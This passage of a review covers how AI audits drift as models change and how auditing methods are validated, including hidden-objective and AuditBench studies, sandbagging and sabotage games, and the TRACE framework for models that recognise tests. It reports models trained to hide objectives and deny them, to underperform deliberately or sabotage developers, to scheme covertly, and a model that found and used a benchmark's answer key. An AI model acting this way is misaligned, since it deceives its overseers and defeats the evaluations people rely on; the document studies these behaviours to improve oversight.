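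The overall pattern of effects differed between the original model and its successor in all four pairs. For the elite premium, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction across all the pairs. Only the OpenAI models ran on the same day, so the other comparisons combine the effect of a new model with that of a year's delay.

DeepSeek's premium for elite founders also shifted from larger amounts towards more frequent funding. The older model funded them 7 percentage points more often and gave those it funded €30,435 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave those it funded only €9,403 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the premium had fallen by two thirds, although the total advantage had more than doubled.

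Five weeks later, Facchini ran the September models again, with Gemini 3.8 Flash in place of 3.7. Three of the five models whose names were unchanged showed no significant change after correction. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88, or from about €37,000 to €71,000 in euros. This change was significant at name level, although the model name returned with each response was the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but this change was significant only at call level.

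The Claude result makes the year-long comparison harder to interpret. With one run per date, a significant difference shows only that two runs differ. If a model's behaviour varies enough from run to run, that could happen even if the provider had changed nothing. GPT-4.1's elite premium barely moved between September and October, which suggests it is fairly stable, but that is a single repetition. Several runs at each date would separate ordinary variation from lasting change.

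### Six pitches

The October round tested whether the premium depended on the language-learning pitch. Six models judged that pitch and five others, which were for delivery-routing software, automated bookkeeping, energy monitoring, a physiotherapy app and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. Each of the 36 combinations of model and pitch took 5,400 calls, for a total of 194,400.

The elite premium was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations after correction. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose premium for the energy-monitoring pitch was slightly negative (d = −0.01). Averaged over the six pitches, the premium ranged from 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.72 for Claude.

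Facchini wrote an analysis plan before this round, but the count of 33 comes from an analysis that departs from it. The plan was to measure only the amounts given to funded founders. On that measure, the premium was again significant in 33 combinations at name level, but the exceptions now included DeepSeek's response to the physiotherapy app. A two-sided version of the main test gives 32. The hypothesis as written required a premium in every combination, so it narrowly failed.

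The size of the premium varied more than its direction. Mistral's largest premium was 2.7 times its smallest. Every model received the pitches in the same order, so part of this variation could reflect changes during the run.

### Evidence anchoring

Facchini explains these results with a theory of "evidence anchoring", which concerns how long audit evidence can support accountability. The answer depends on whether a property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on whether the organisation that answers for the system also controls changes to it. The study covers only cases in which the property belongs to the class and an outside provider controls the model. The theory makes four propositions about them:

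1. A property of the class persists when the provider changes the model.
2. Evidence about a particular model expires through version drift or product drift, whether or not the property persists.
3. Neither the organisation nor the regulator can see from the evidence or the model's response when this happens, and no provider has a duty to announce it.
4. An organisation that relies on such an audit is therefore accounting for a model it does not control, with evidence that may describe a model no longer in use.

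The first proposition is close to true by definition. If a bias disappeared in a successor, a defender could say it had never belonged to the class. Facchini avoids this by stating that such a disappearance would count against the theory. The second proposition needs an equivalence margin to determine which changes make an audit expire.

For the third, Facchini examined the public documents of the five developers and Together AI, and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes. OpenAI and Mistral each stated a six-month notice period for generally available models, but gave about three months for GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large 2411. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for shortening it. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it disclosed in a changelog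 but not in the responses. Facchini coded the documents alone with help from a language model, so nobody has checked whether a second reader would agree.

An organisation can do more than the third proposition suggests. It can repeat the audit, as Facchini did, or test whether an endpoint has changed, although such tests can miss small changes.

### Whether ten models can represent a class

A class property, such as a bias that many models share, differs from class-level evidence, which fits many candidates and so cannot single one out. The elite premium appears to be a class property, but the measurements are strong evidence about the individual models. GPT-4.1's premium in 2025 was about 18 standard errors above zero, so chance variation between calls does not explain it. But the premium would be nearly useless for identifying an anonymous model, because every model in the study showed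 it.

The premium was positive in all 16 model-runs on the main pitch, but six of those runs were repeats, so they covered only ten models. If the ten were a random sample of independent models, the formula for a run without failures would give an upper bound of 26% on the share of the class that lacks the premium. Models from one developer are likely to share data and training methods, so the five developers could each be counted once, which raises the bound to 45%.

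Even these bounds are optimistic, because the sample was not random. Facchini chose the first four models for their wide use and their developers' regions, and most of the later models were successors to those four. Facchini also chose the elite premium partly because it appeared across models, so it is a favourable case for the theory that biases persist. Other biases may be less stable, as the effect of French names on GPT-4.1 suggests.

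To make a claim about the class, the auditor would have to define it, for example as all general-purpose language models available through commercial APIs on a given date. The auditor would list the models in the class and sample them at random, making sure to include many developers and counting closely related models as partly redundant. The auditor would need 59 independent models, all showing the premium, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the class lack it.

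This would not necessarily take more calls than Facchini made. A simple comparison with about 800 calls per model would detect a d of 0.2 about 80% of the time and a d of 0.4 almost always. Testing 59 models would take about 47,000 calls, less than a fifth of Facchini's total. Spreading the calls over more models would make each estimate less precise but give better evidence about the class. To test Facchini's explanation that models share the premium because they learn from similar data, a researcher would also need models trained on different data.

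### New York City's one-year rule

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) forbids employers from screening candidates or employees with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law covers neither venture capital nor bias by university, so the study does not show that any hiring tool violates it. But if a hiring model's effects change as GPT-4.1's did, an audit can become inaccurate while still legally valid.

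The city's audit rule, *Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, requires a new audit after a year but not when a vendor changes the model inside the tool. Neither the law nor this rule specifies how much change makes a tool new, though one could argue that a new model does and that the tool then needs its own audit. In the city's example, the auditor uses records that a vendor has collected from several employers. If the model changed while the vendor was collecting them, the audit averages over versions, some of which may no longer exist. The year runs from the date of the audit, not the date of the records. An auditor may use test data instead, as Facchini did, but according to the law firm Seyfarth, the published summary must then explain why and describe how the auditor obtained the data.

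The rule's main measure for tools that select candidates is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the example, a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, which gives women a ratio of 0.979. In Facchini's data, the ratio for founders from non-elite universities would fall from about 0.89 with the older DeepSeek model to 0.63 with its successor. With GPT-4.1 it would be exactly 1, because GPT-4.1 funded every founder and varied only the amount it offered. For tools that give scores, the rule compares the proportion of each group that receives high scores, so an auditor who treated the offers as scores might still detect the premium.

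The rule also does not require a statement of uncertainty. Another of the city's examples gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33 for a tool that scores "culture fit". That figure is based on only 12 women, three of whom had high scores. A 95% confidence interval for their rate of high scores runs from about 5% to 57%.

More frequent audits alone would not fix the law's other weaknesses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a report in which the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to city guidance cited in the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, employers do not have to act on an audit's findings, although they may face discrimination claims under other laws.

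### Dating, recording and repeating an audit

Facchini proposes that every audit result carry a date and a record of which model answered. For each response, the record would contain the model name requested, the name of the model served and, where available, a fingerprint of the provider's configuration. The auditor would also keep the exact prompt and the rules for measuring the outcome. The auditor might then report that on 14 September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered elite founders more, by a d of 0.47 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.52), for one pitch and 36 names. The auditor would not extend this claim to later dates or other models.

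Such records are easy to keep, but they depend on what the provider reports. Claude's premium changed while the served model name stayed the same, so a version record would not have revealed the change. Facchini therefore wants providers to state in every response which version produced it and to keep fixed versions stable.

Facchini would also replace the fixed interval between audits with a duty to repeat the audit when the model changes. This could require frequent audits. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and redirected its name to another model eight weeks later, so an audit of it would have stayed valid for eight weeks at most. Choosing a fixed version reduces the number of repeats, but the provider can still retire that version. Providers may not announce version drift, so an organisation would also need to run checks even when it has heard of no change.

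Repeating the audit takes 5,400 calls per model for each pitch, or 32,400 per model for all six. At call level, two runs of 5,400 calls each have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.10 in the elite premium. Detecting a change of 0.20 would take about a quarter as many calls, around 1,350 per run, so an organisation could run small checks often and repeat the full audit when one of them found a difference. The paper gives no prices, but an independent auditor's fees would probably be higher than the cost of the calls.

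Stability also has drawbacks for providers and users. A provider that promises to offer an old version must keep running it, and some changes are improvements. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model with a new safety filter and the same weights. A strict rule against changes would have prevented this, while a duty to re-audit after every such change would have required all affected customers to repeat their tests. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can decide when the model changes, but it has to maintain the model and its safety filters itself.

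## Audits of models with deliberately planted behaviours

Repeating an audit can show whether its result changes, but not whether it is right. To measure how often an auditing method is right, researchers need models for which they already know the answer. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. The detection rate is how often the auditors find the behaviour. The false-positive rate is how often they report one in a model without a planted behaviour. PCAST asked for the same kind of measurement in fingerprint comparison.

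### The hidden-objective experiment

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four human teams investigate it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes the training. It began with invented documents about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training by imitating human raters. In these documents, reward models favour 52 odd habits, such as recommending films or writing numbers with needless decimal places. Further training taught the model to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

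*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the model's hidden objective. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams investigated the same model, so the result provides little evidence about the detection of other hidden behaviours. The experiment also could not measure a false-positive rate, because it did not include a model without a hidden objective.

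Human teams cannot repeat such an experiment once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal calculations. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The short announcement gives only the 42%, which readers could easily mistake for the success rate of a single agent. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had used this model while developing the agent. The training-data search and interpretability tools were key to success, so neither rate applies to an auditor with only black-box access, who sees just the model's inputs and outputs.

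Even a close copy of the model can give different results. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and tried two black-box techniques from the original experiment. The first asks the model to write the user's next message, and the second has it complete a text about "the assistant". In the original experiment, the first revealed information about the reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. In the replication, both essentially failed in 100 samples each. A technique that works 1.2% of the time would reveal nothing in 100 samples about 30% of the time, so the first failure is weak evidence that the models differ. The second technique would almost never reveal nothing in 100 samples if it still worked 11.4% of the time.

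### AuditBench

AuditBench covers many more models, 56 in all. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation, and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess to its behaviour, using one of two methods, which gives four versions of each behaviour.

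The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which knew that each model had a planted behaviour but not which one. After investigating, it submitted up to ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools and ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set. These are six of the results:

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Runs in which a guess was right |
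|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a text outside any conversation. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer. Without the helper model, which writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, these techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Steering changes the model's internal activity to make it more honest. However, the steered models often claimed to have faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

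The average success rates hide large differences between models. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 87% and 83% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. In the hardest group, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

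Detection rates varied just as much between behaviours. With ordinary chat alone, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17. In one model, it found opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs, compared with 15 when it had text completion with a helper. Because the agent misses some behaviours nearly every time, repeating an unsuccessful audit with the same tools may add little evidence.

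The scoring is also generous, because a run counts as a success even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. The 58% is therefore not the probability that any particular guess is correct.

### Strong evidence and evidence that fits many behaviours

AuditBench also measures whether the tools produce useful evidence, regardless of what the agent does with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each tool output alongside a description of the true behaviour and judged whether the output would help an auditor who did not know the behaviour. An output counted as strong evidence if it revealed the behaviour or pointed clearly towards the right subject, but not if it was generic or consistent with many behaviours. The measure is the share of models for which at least 10% of a tool's outputs were strong evidence.

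The agent sometimes had strong evidence but still failed to identify the planted behaviour. One model was trained to become more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's reports described this pattern, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore warn that testing tools in isolation may give a misleading idea of their practical value.

The measure resembles the distinction between class-level and individualising evidence, but it does not give a likelihood ratio. The judge assessed whether an output looked specific to the behaviour, without counting how often models lacking the behaviour produce similar outputs. The judge was also given the correct answer, which may have led it to overrate weak connections, much as Mayfield's clean print influenced the FBI's examiners. The researchers could check for this by having the judge compare each model's outputs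 with the 13 behaviours that the model does not have. The share of these comparisons rated as strong evidence would be a false-positive rate.

### From detection rates to likelihood ratios

If d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate, the likelihood ratios for the claim that a model has a hidden behaviour are

"found": d / f

"not found": (1 − d) / (1 − f)

The following example is invented, but its detection rates are close to AuditBench's best result for one group of models, its overall result for ordinary chat, and its average for the hardest group. The example assumes a 10% false-positive rate and a 20% probability before the audit that the model has a hidden behaviour.

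| Detection rate | Ratio for "found" | Probability after "found" | Ratio for "not found" | Probability after "not found" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 8.7 | 69% | 0.14 | 3% |
| 36% | 3.6 | 47% | 0.71 | 15% |
| 22% | 2.2 | 35% | 0.87 | 18% |

A method that misses most hidden behaviours can still provide good evidence when it finds one, provided false positives are rare, but it provides almost none when it finds nothing. At a detection rate of 22%, finding nothing lowers the probability that the behaviour is present only from 20% to 18%, because auditors would usually find nothing even if it were there. Eliminating false positives entirely would lower the likelihood ratio for "not found" only to 0.78, whereas reducing their rate to 1% would raise the ratio for "found" to 22.

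### Tests on clean models

The false-positive rate in the example is invented because AuditBench reports no runs of its agent on clean models. The agent's instructions encouraged it to submit nearly ten guesses if the evidence allowed, so it might well have reported several behaviours in a clean model. Two smaller experiments included clean models and got opposite results.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had auditors look for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. In the first phase, the auditors flagged one of the two underperforming models and all three clean ones. The team that made the models had designed the clean ones to look suspicious, and Taylor and colleagues consider the sample too small to estimate detection rates. Taken at face value, the counts would make a flag evidence that a model is clean, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5.

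Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a shortened version of Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two clean models. A human auditor, using an automated auditor's results, correctly identified all five within two hours. Tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. But with so few models, the results are still compatible with a detection rate as low as 37% and a false-positive rate as high as 78%.

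The success also depended on the human. The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The automated auditor had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but those examples got lost among thousands of conversations in which all the models, including the clean ones, sometimes misbehaved. Auditors who relied on the automated scores alone could not claim the detection rate of the whole procedure. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly sabotaging Anthropic. They do not extend this conclusion to models that hide their sabotage, which these saboteurs had not learned to do.

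"Clean" only means that nobody planted a behaviour. One of the two clean models gave a false and misleading report while acting as a monitor, so an auditor who reported dishonesty would have had some basis for it. Similarly, an error in the training data for AuditBench caused some models to write the user's next message after finishing their own. Before the researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, an auditor who reported this fault would have received no credit. A false-positive rate therefore has to refer to a specific claim, such as "this model sabotages its developer's work". By the formula for a run without failures, showing that this rate is below 10% would require no false positives across 29 independent clean models.

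### How background information changes an automated auditor's scores

Detection and false-positive rates apply to a whole audit procedure, including the information the auditor receives. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, measured how much that information matters. They used Petri, in which an auditor model invents a scenario and plays both the user and the computer system. A judge model scores the audited model's behaviour from 1 to 10. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited both Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the scores were averages from three judges.

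Some auditors received no extra material. Others could browse an existing software project, which earlier work had found to make the scenarios more realistic. A third group received a summary of a related benchmark and transcripts of the audited model taking it. The table gives the mean scores for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. Each mean comes from 20 audits, except one that comes from 18.

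| Auditor and audited model | No extra material | Software project | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok and DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok and Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Across all four pairs, the transcripts multiplied the odds of a higher score by 24.7, while the software project cut them by 72%. The project had little effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's audits, but their scores were already near the minimum. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect of either the transcripts or the project for sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests.

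The transcripts explain little of the increase, since auditors who received only the benchmark's summary obtained most of it, perhaps because they learned from the summary what sort of situation to create. The increase disappeared when the researchers switched to another team's instructions for testing reward hacking. With a whole library of projects, the decrease from browsing software recurred in three of the four pairs.

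Suppose a report gives Grok 4.5 a reward-hacking score of 4.8, with Grok as the auditor and no extra material. The 95% confidence interval, from 3.7 to 5.9, covers only the variation between repeated audits with that same setup. Changing the auditor's material moved the score to 1.3 or 9.1. Scores also varied with the choice of auditor, as DeepSeek scored 1.7 with one and 3.9 with the other.

Relying on a single judge adds further uncertainty. The three judges agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.63 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the same judges rescored the follow-up audits with the other team's yes-or-no question, the effect of browsing software was no longer significant, probably in part because yes-or-no answers are less sensitive than a ten-point scale. A report that gives one score from one auditor and one judge should therefore present it as the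 result of that set-up, describe the instructions and background material, and ideally give scores from several auditors and judges. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors in a pilot study.

The experiment cannot show which score is most accurate, because the audited models had no planted behaviour. A higher score could mean that the auditor had become better at exposing a real tendency, or that it had created a situation in which almost any model would cheat. Running the same set-ups on models with known behaviours, and on clean ones, would help distinguish these explanations.

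### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

The main objection to measuring detection rates this way is that planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training. They may be easier to find because training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal workings, while natural behaviours may leave more diffuse traces. But Taylor and colleagues point out that models trained directly to underperform may be harder to catch than models that come to do so by accident. A model trained directly need not reason about underperforming in its written working, where an auditor could read it.

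The researchers mostly accept the objection. Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative, but values them because audit results can be checked against a known answer. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which training method best imitates the difficulty of auditing future models, and recommend testing auditing tools on models made in many different ways. Treutlein and colleagues concede that their saboteur models may confess because of how they were trained, but note that the auditor also found actual sabotage by all three.

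Testing on varied models reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In AuditBench, the average success rate for the same 14 behaviours ranged from 22% to 51% when only the training method changed. The rate for natural behaviours could lie outside that range. An audit report can say that its method found 58% of the behaviours planted in a named set of models, but not that it would find 58% of all hidden behaviours. If the audit finds nothing, the report should also give the detection rate for the hardest group of test models, because an average that includes easier models could make "not found" look more reassuring than it is.

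## TRACE: restricting safety claims when a model may recognise the test

The audits described so far rely on a model behaving during an audit as it does in ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 10% of the runs in which it does not recognise the test and in none of the others, while a safe model never misbehaves. If the unsafe model never recognises the test, 100 independent runs without misbehaviour are about 38,000 times as likely from the safe model as from the unsafe one. That ratio falls to about 2,200 if the unsafe model recognises the test in 26% of runs, and to about 2.7 if it does so in 90%.

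### Evidence that models recognise tests and act on it

A model schemes when it covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to scheme. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that after this training the models took fewer covert actions in tests but showed more awareness of their situation. The researchers also found that suppressing the models' reasoning about being tested led to more covert actions, and introducing it led to fewer.

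Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the experiment is good evidence that recognising a test can cause better behaviour. At least part of the improvement from the training may therefore disappear when a model does not think it is being tested. The experiment does not show how much, because the scenarios were still tests even when the models did not reason about being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar finding by Anthropic. When Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from mentioning that it was being tested, the model was in some cases more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

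Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to look for this in a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading its input and writing its output. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction.

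In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the explanations showed signs that Claude recognised the test in 16% of cases, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% in real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on. The method evidently detects something that is much more common in tests. But the explanations are sometimes wrong, and Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means before relying on them.

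The clearest case of a model acting on its recognition of a test involves BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-research questions. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had noticed that the questions were oddly specific, guessed that they came from a benchmark, worked out which one, and then found and used the answer key.

Such behaviour can have little effect on the overall score. In corrections to the model's system card, Anthropic describes an improved check that flagged three more unintended solutions in the best single-agent run. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The check also flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent run. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, and the system still solved eight.

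Other studies found smaller effects on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one experiment in which only five of 25 models changed their compliance rate by more than one percentage point depending on the context, and another in which openly stated test recognition had little effect on behaviour. An auditor therefore needs to measure the change in behaviour rather than infer it from recognition alone.

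### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues define this change as the Evaluation Differential. The auditor chooses a property, such as the rate of covert actions, and gives the model the same tasks in two sets of contexts. The test-like contexts contain cues typical of evaluations, and the deployment-like ones approximate ordinary use. A context includes the system prompt, the available tools and the wording around the task. If P_T is the property's average rate in the test-like contexts and P_D its average rate in the deployment-like ones, then

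ED = P_T − P_D

For a harmful behaviour, a negative differential means the model behaves worse in deployment than in tests. The auditor must score both sets by the same rule, or a change in scoring could be mistaken for a change in behaviour. The definition does not require the model to recognise the test. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that measured sycophancy differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their messages as questions.

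To compare different properties, the auditor can normalise the differential by expressing it as a Cohen's d. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend reporting the raw differential as well, because it is easier to compare with a safety limit.

An average score across test-like and deployment-like contexts cannot reveal the differential between them. Suppose an evaluator draws half the contexts from each set and reports one average. Model A has the property every time in test-like contexts and never in deployment-like ones. Model B has it half the time in both. Both models average 50%, but A's differential is 100 percentage points and B's is zero. Because the average is the same under both hypotheses, its likelihood ratio is 1, and further runs only estimate the same 50% more precisely. A benchmark that uses only test-like contexts cannot reveal the differential either, because model A would score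 the same as a model that has the property everywhere.

### The four verdicts

What the differential means for a safety claim depends on the form of the claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues give four possible verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies | What the evaluator can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | The claim is that a behaviour can occur, or sets a bound that the differential is known to support | The behaviour under the tested conditions, or the bound |
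| ED-degraded | The claim is about how often a behaviour occurs, and the differential is not trivial | A range or direction for deployment, but not the measured rate |
| ED-inverted | The claim sets a limit, and the differential puts the deployment rate on the wrong side of it | The result in test-like contexts only |
| ED-undetermined | The auditor cannot estimate the differential, or the estimate is too noisy | A weakened claim, with a statement of what evidence would settle it |

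In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of cases in deployment. Other evidence suggests a differential of about −20 percentage points. The estimated deployment rate is then

P_D = P_T − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

The test result appeared to support the claim, but the deployment rate is well over the limit, so the claim is ED-inverted. The same evidence would lead to different verdicts on other claims. "This model can scheme" would be stable, because the evaluator observed scheming. "This model schemes 5% of the time" would be degraded. A claim that the model schemes at most 30% of the time would still hold.

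With a limit of 10%, the claim fails if the differential is below −5 points, so the auditor needs enough runs to rule out a differential that low. If the true rate is 5% in both sets of contexts, then with 100 independent runs in each, the 95% confidence interval for the differential extends about 6 points either side of the estimate, which is too wide. With 300 runs in each, it extends about 3.5 points either side.

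An auditor who has measured the deployment-like rate directly does not need the differential to judge this claim, because a measured rate of 25% already refutes a limit of 10%. The differential is more useful when the auditor has to take it from another experiment, which in the example changed the model's awareness of being tested. The 25% estimate then depends on the assumption that a model behaves in deployment as it does in a test with that awareness suppressed.

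### The steps of a TRACE audit

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a procedure called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation). It takes an existing evaluation and a claim based on it, and produces a version of the claim that the evidence supports.

1. Claim scoping. The auditor quotes the claim and states the property, the scoring rule, whether higher or lower values are safer, the form of the claim, the intended deployment, the source of the evidence and the model version.
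2. Cue naturalness audit. The auditor constructs the two sets of contexts and asks independent raters to sort samples from them without knowing which is which. A second model may also sort them. The auditor lists the features that distinguish the sets. If the auditor cannot construct defensible deployment-like contexts, the verdict is ED-undetermined.
3. Evidence-layer probe. The auditor gathers the available evidence of four kinds: differences in behaviour, statements by the model that it is being tested, internal signs of recognition, and sensitivity to particular cues.
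4. Counterfactual replay and cue ablation. The auditor runs the tasks again in deployment-like contexts on the same model version and estimates the differential with a confidence interval. The auditor then removes the suspected cues one at a time to see which of them matter to the claim.
5. Claim restriction. The auditor chooses a verdict and writes the restricted claim next to the original one, with the reason for the change.

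Behaviour comes first among the kinds of evidence because safety claims are about behaviour and an outside auditor can observe it through an API. Examining internal signs usually requires the developer's cooperation. A model's own statements are easy to collect, but a model may recognise a test without saying so, and training can suppress such statements.

The sorting test in step 2 gives only partial assurance, because the model may detect differences between the two sets that human raters miss.

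### What a TRACE report must contain

The minimum requirements fall into four groups:

| Requirement | What the auditor reports | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Task-context mapping | The matching deployment-like task, or a verdict of ED-undetermined if there is none; system prompts, tools, surrounding software and any markers specific to the evaluator | To separate the effect of context from a difference in difficulty |
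| Statistics and thresholds | The raw differential; the normalised one, if used, with the figures behind it; sample sizes, intervals and the uncertainty of any judge model; for a limit, its value and the safe direction, both fixed in advance | To distinguish a real difference from noise, and to prevent the auditor from choosing the limit after seeing the result |
| Operational provenance | Endpoint, model version, date of access, sampling settings, tool configuration, query budget and excluded cases | To guard against unannounced changes to the model and selective reporting |
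| Evidence and property | Which of the four kinds of evidence were available, including a statement if internal evidence was not; a separate differential for each property | To prevent readers from treating one number as a verdict on the whole model |

The report also gives the results of removing each cue and the share of the original tasks that the auditor replayed. The share matters because replay is resource-intensive and most audits will replay only a sample. Setting the limit in advance serves the same purpose as setting an equivalence margin in advance.

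A developer could still reword a claim until it passes. Printing the original claim beside the restricted one shows the change, but readers have to notice that the second claim is weaker. Vishwarupe and colleagues also suggest a public register with a separate entry for each claim in a system card, so that later auditors can revise one claim without rewriting the whole document.

### Three incidents, judged from published reports

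Vishwarupe and colleagues applied TRACE to three published cases, one of which involved two claims:

| Evidence | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | The model researches the web as well as its score indicates | Stable as a claim about what it did in the test, degraded as a claim about ordinary use |
| Internal recognition on SWE-bench Verified | The model programs as well as its score indicates | Undetermined |
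| Internal recognition in the destructive-coding test | Destructive actions stay below a limit | Possibly inverted |
| Anti-scheming training | Scheming stays below a limit after training | At risk of inversion |

For BrowseComp, the published report did not compare the benchmark questions with matching requests from ordinary users. Anthropic's rerun of the 11 flagged problems comes closest to a replay. It shows how much the leaked answers contributed to those results, but the questions still looked like benchmark questions.

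"Possibly inverted" is a strong description of the destructive-coding result, because nobody had measured whether the model behaved differently when it recognised the test. The 16% recognition rate also limits how much recognition could have lowered the rate of destructive actions. If the method caught every case of recognition, and recognition affected only those cases, the rate could be at most 16 percentage points higher without recognition. The deployment rate could differ by more only if the method missed some cases or the contexts differed in other ways. A report that gives a recognition rate could include this calculation, which needs no new runs.

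In the anti-scheming case, the experiment showed the pattern that would produce an inversion, but the published report gave no usable limit to judge it against. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore restrict the claim to a reduction under the reported test conditions that was at least partly due to the model's awareness of being tested.

All these verdicts are based on what developers chose to publish. The three cases show how to classify claims, but not whether auditors can reliably carry out the whole procedure. The paper's most immediate priority for future work is an empirical audit with a developer.

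### Who decides what deployment looks like

Every step after the first depends on the design of the deployment-like contexts. Developers know most about how people use their models, but a developer who designs the contexts alone could choose ones in which the model does well. Vishwarupe and colleagues want outsiders to be able to challenge the design and independent auditors to take part. They also recommend trying several designs, because people use the same model in many ways.

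*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the design of an experiment can matter. It tested 35 openly available models on 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real.

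The sign of the average differential for the graded requests depends on which requests the auditor treats as deployment-like. The differential is −4.8 points with the original requests and +1.0 points with the requests labelled as real. Neither choice is obviously right, because the original requests come from the HarmBench test set and ordinary users rarely say that a situation is real.

The results also depended on how the answers were scored. When another language model judged them, 21 of 140 comparisons with the original requests showed a significant change, but only one did when Nayan and colleagues searched the answers for keywords. Their "Safety Validity Gap" is the size of each change without its sign, though they also report the signed changes. TRACE needs the sign because a 5-point gap can either support a safety limit or break it, depending on its direction.

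Some tasks have no deployment-like version. A competitive benchmark exists only as a test, and a scenario invented to elicit sabotage may too. Under TRACE, claims that results from these tasks extend to deployment are ED-undetermined. That may be right, but many of the most serious safety claims rest on such scenarios, so TRACE may help least with the greatest risks.

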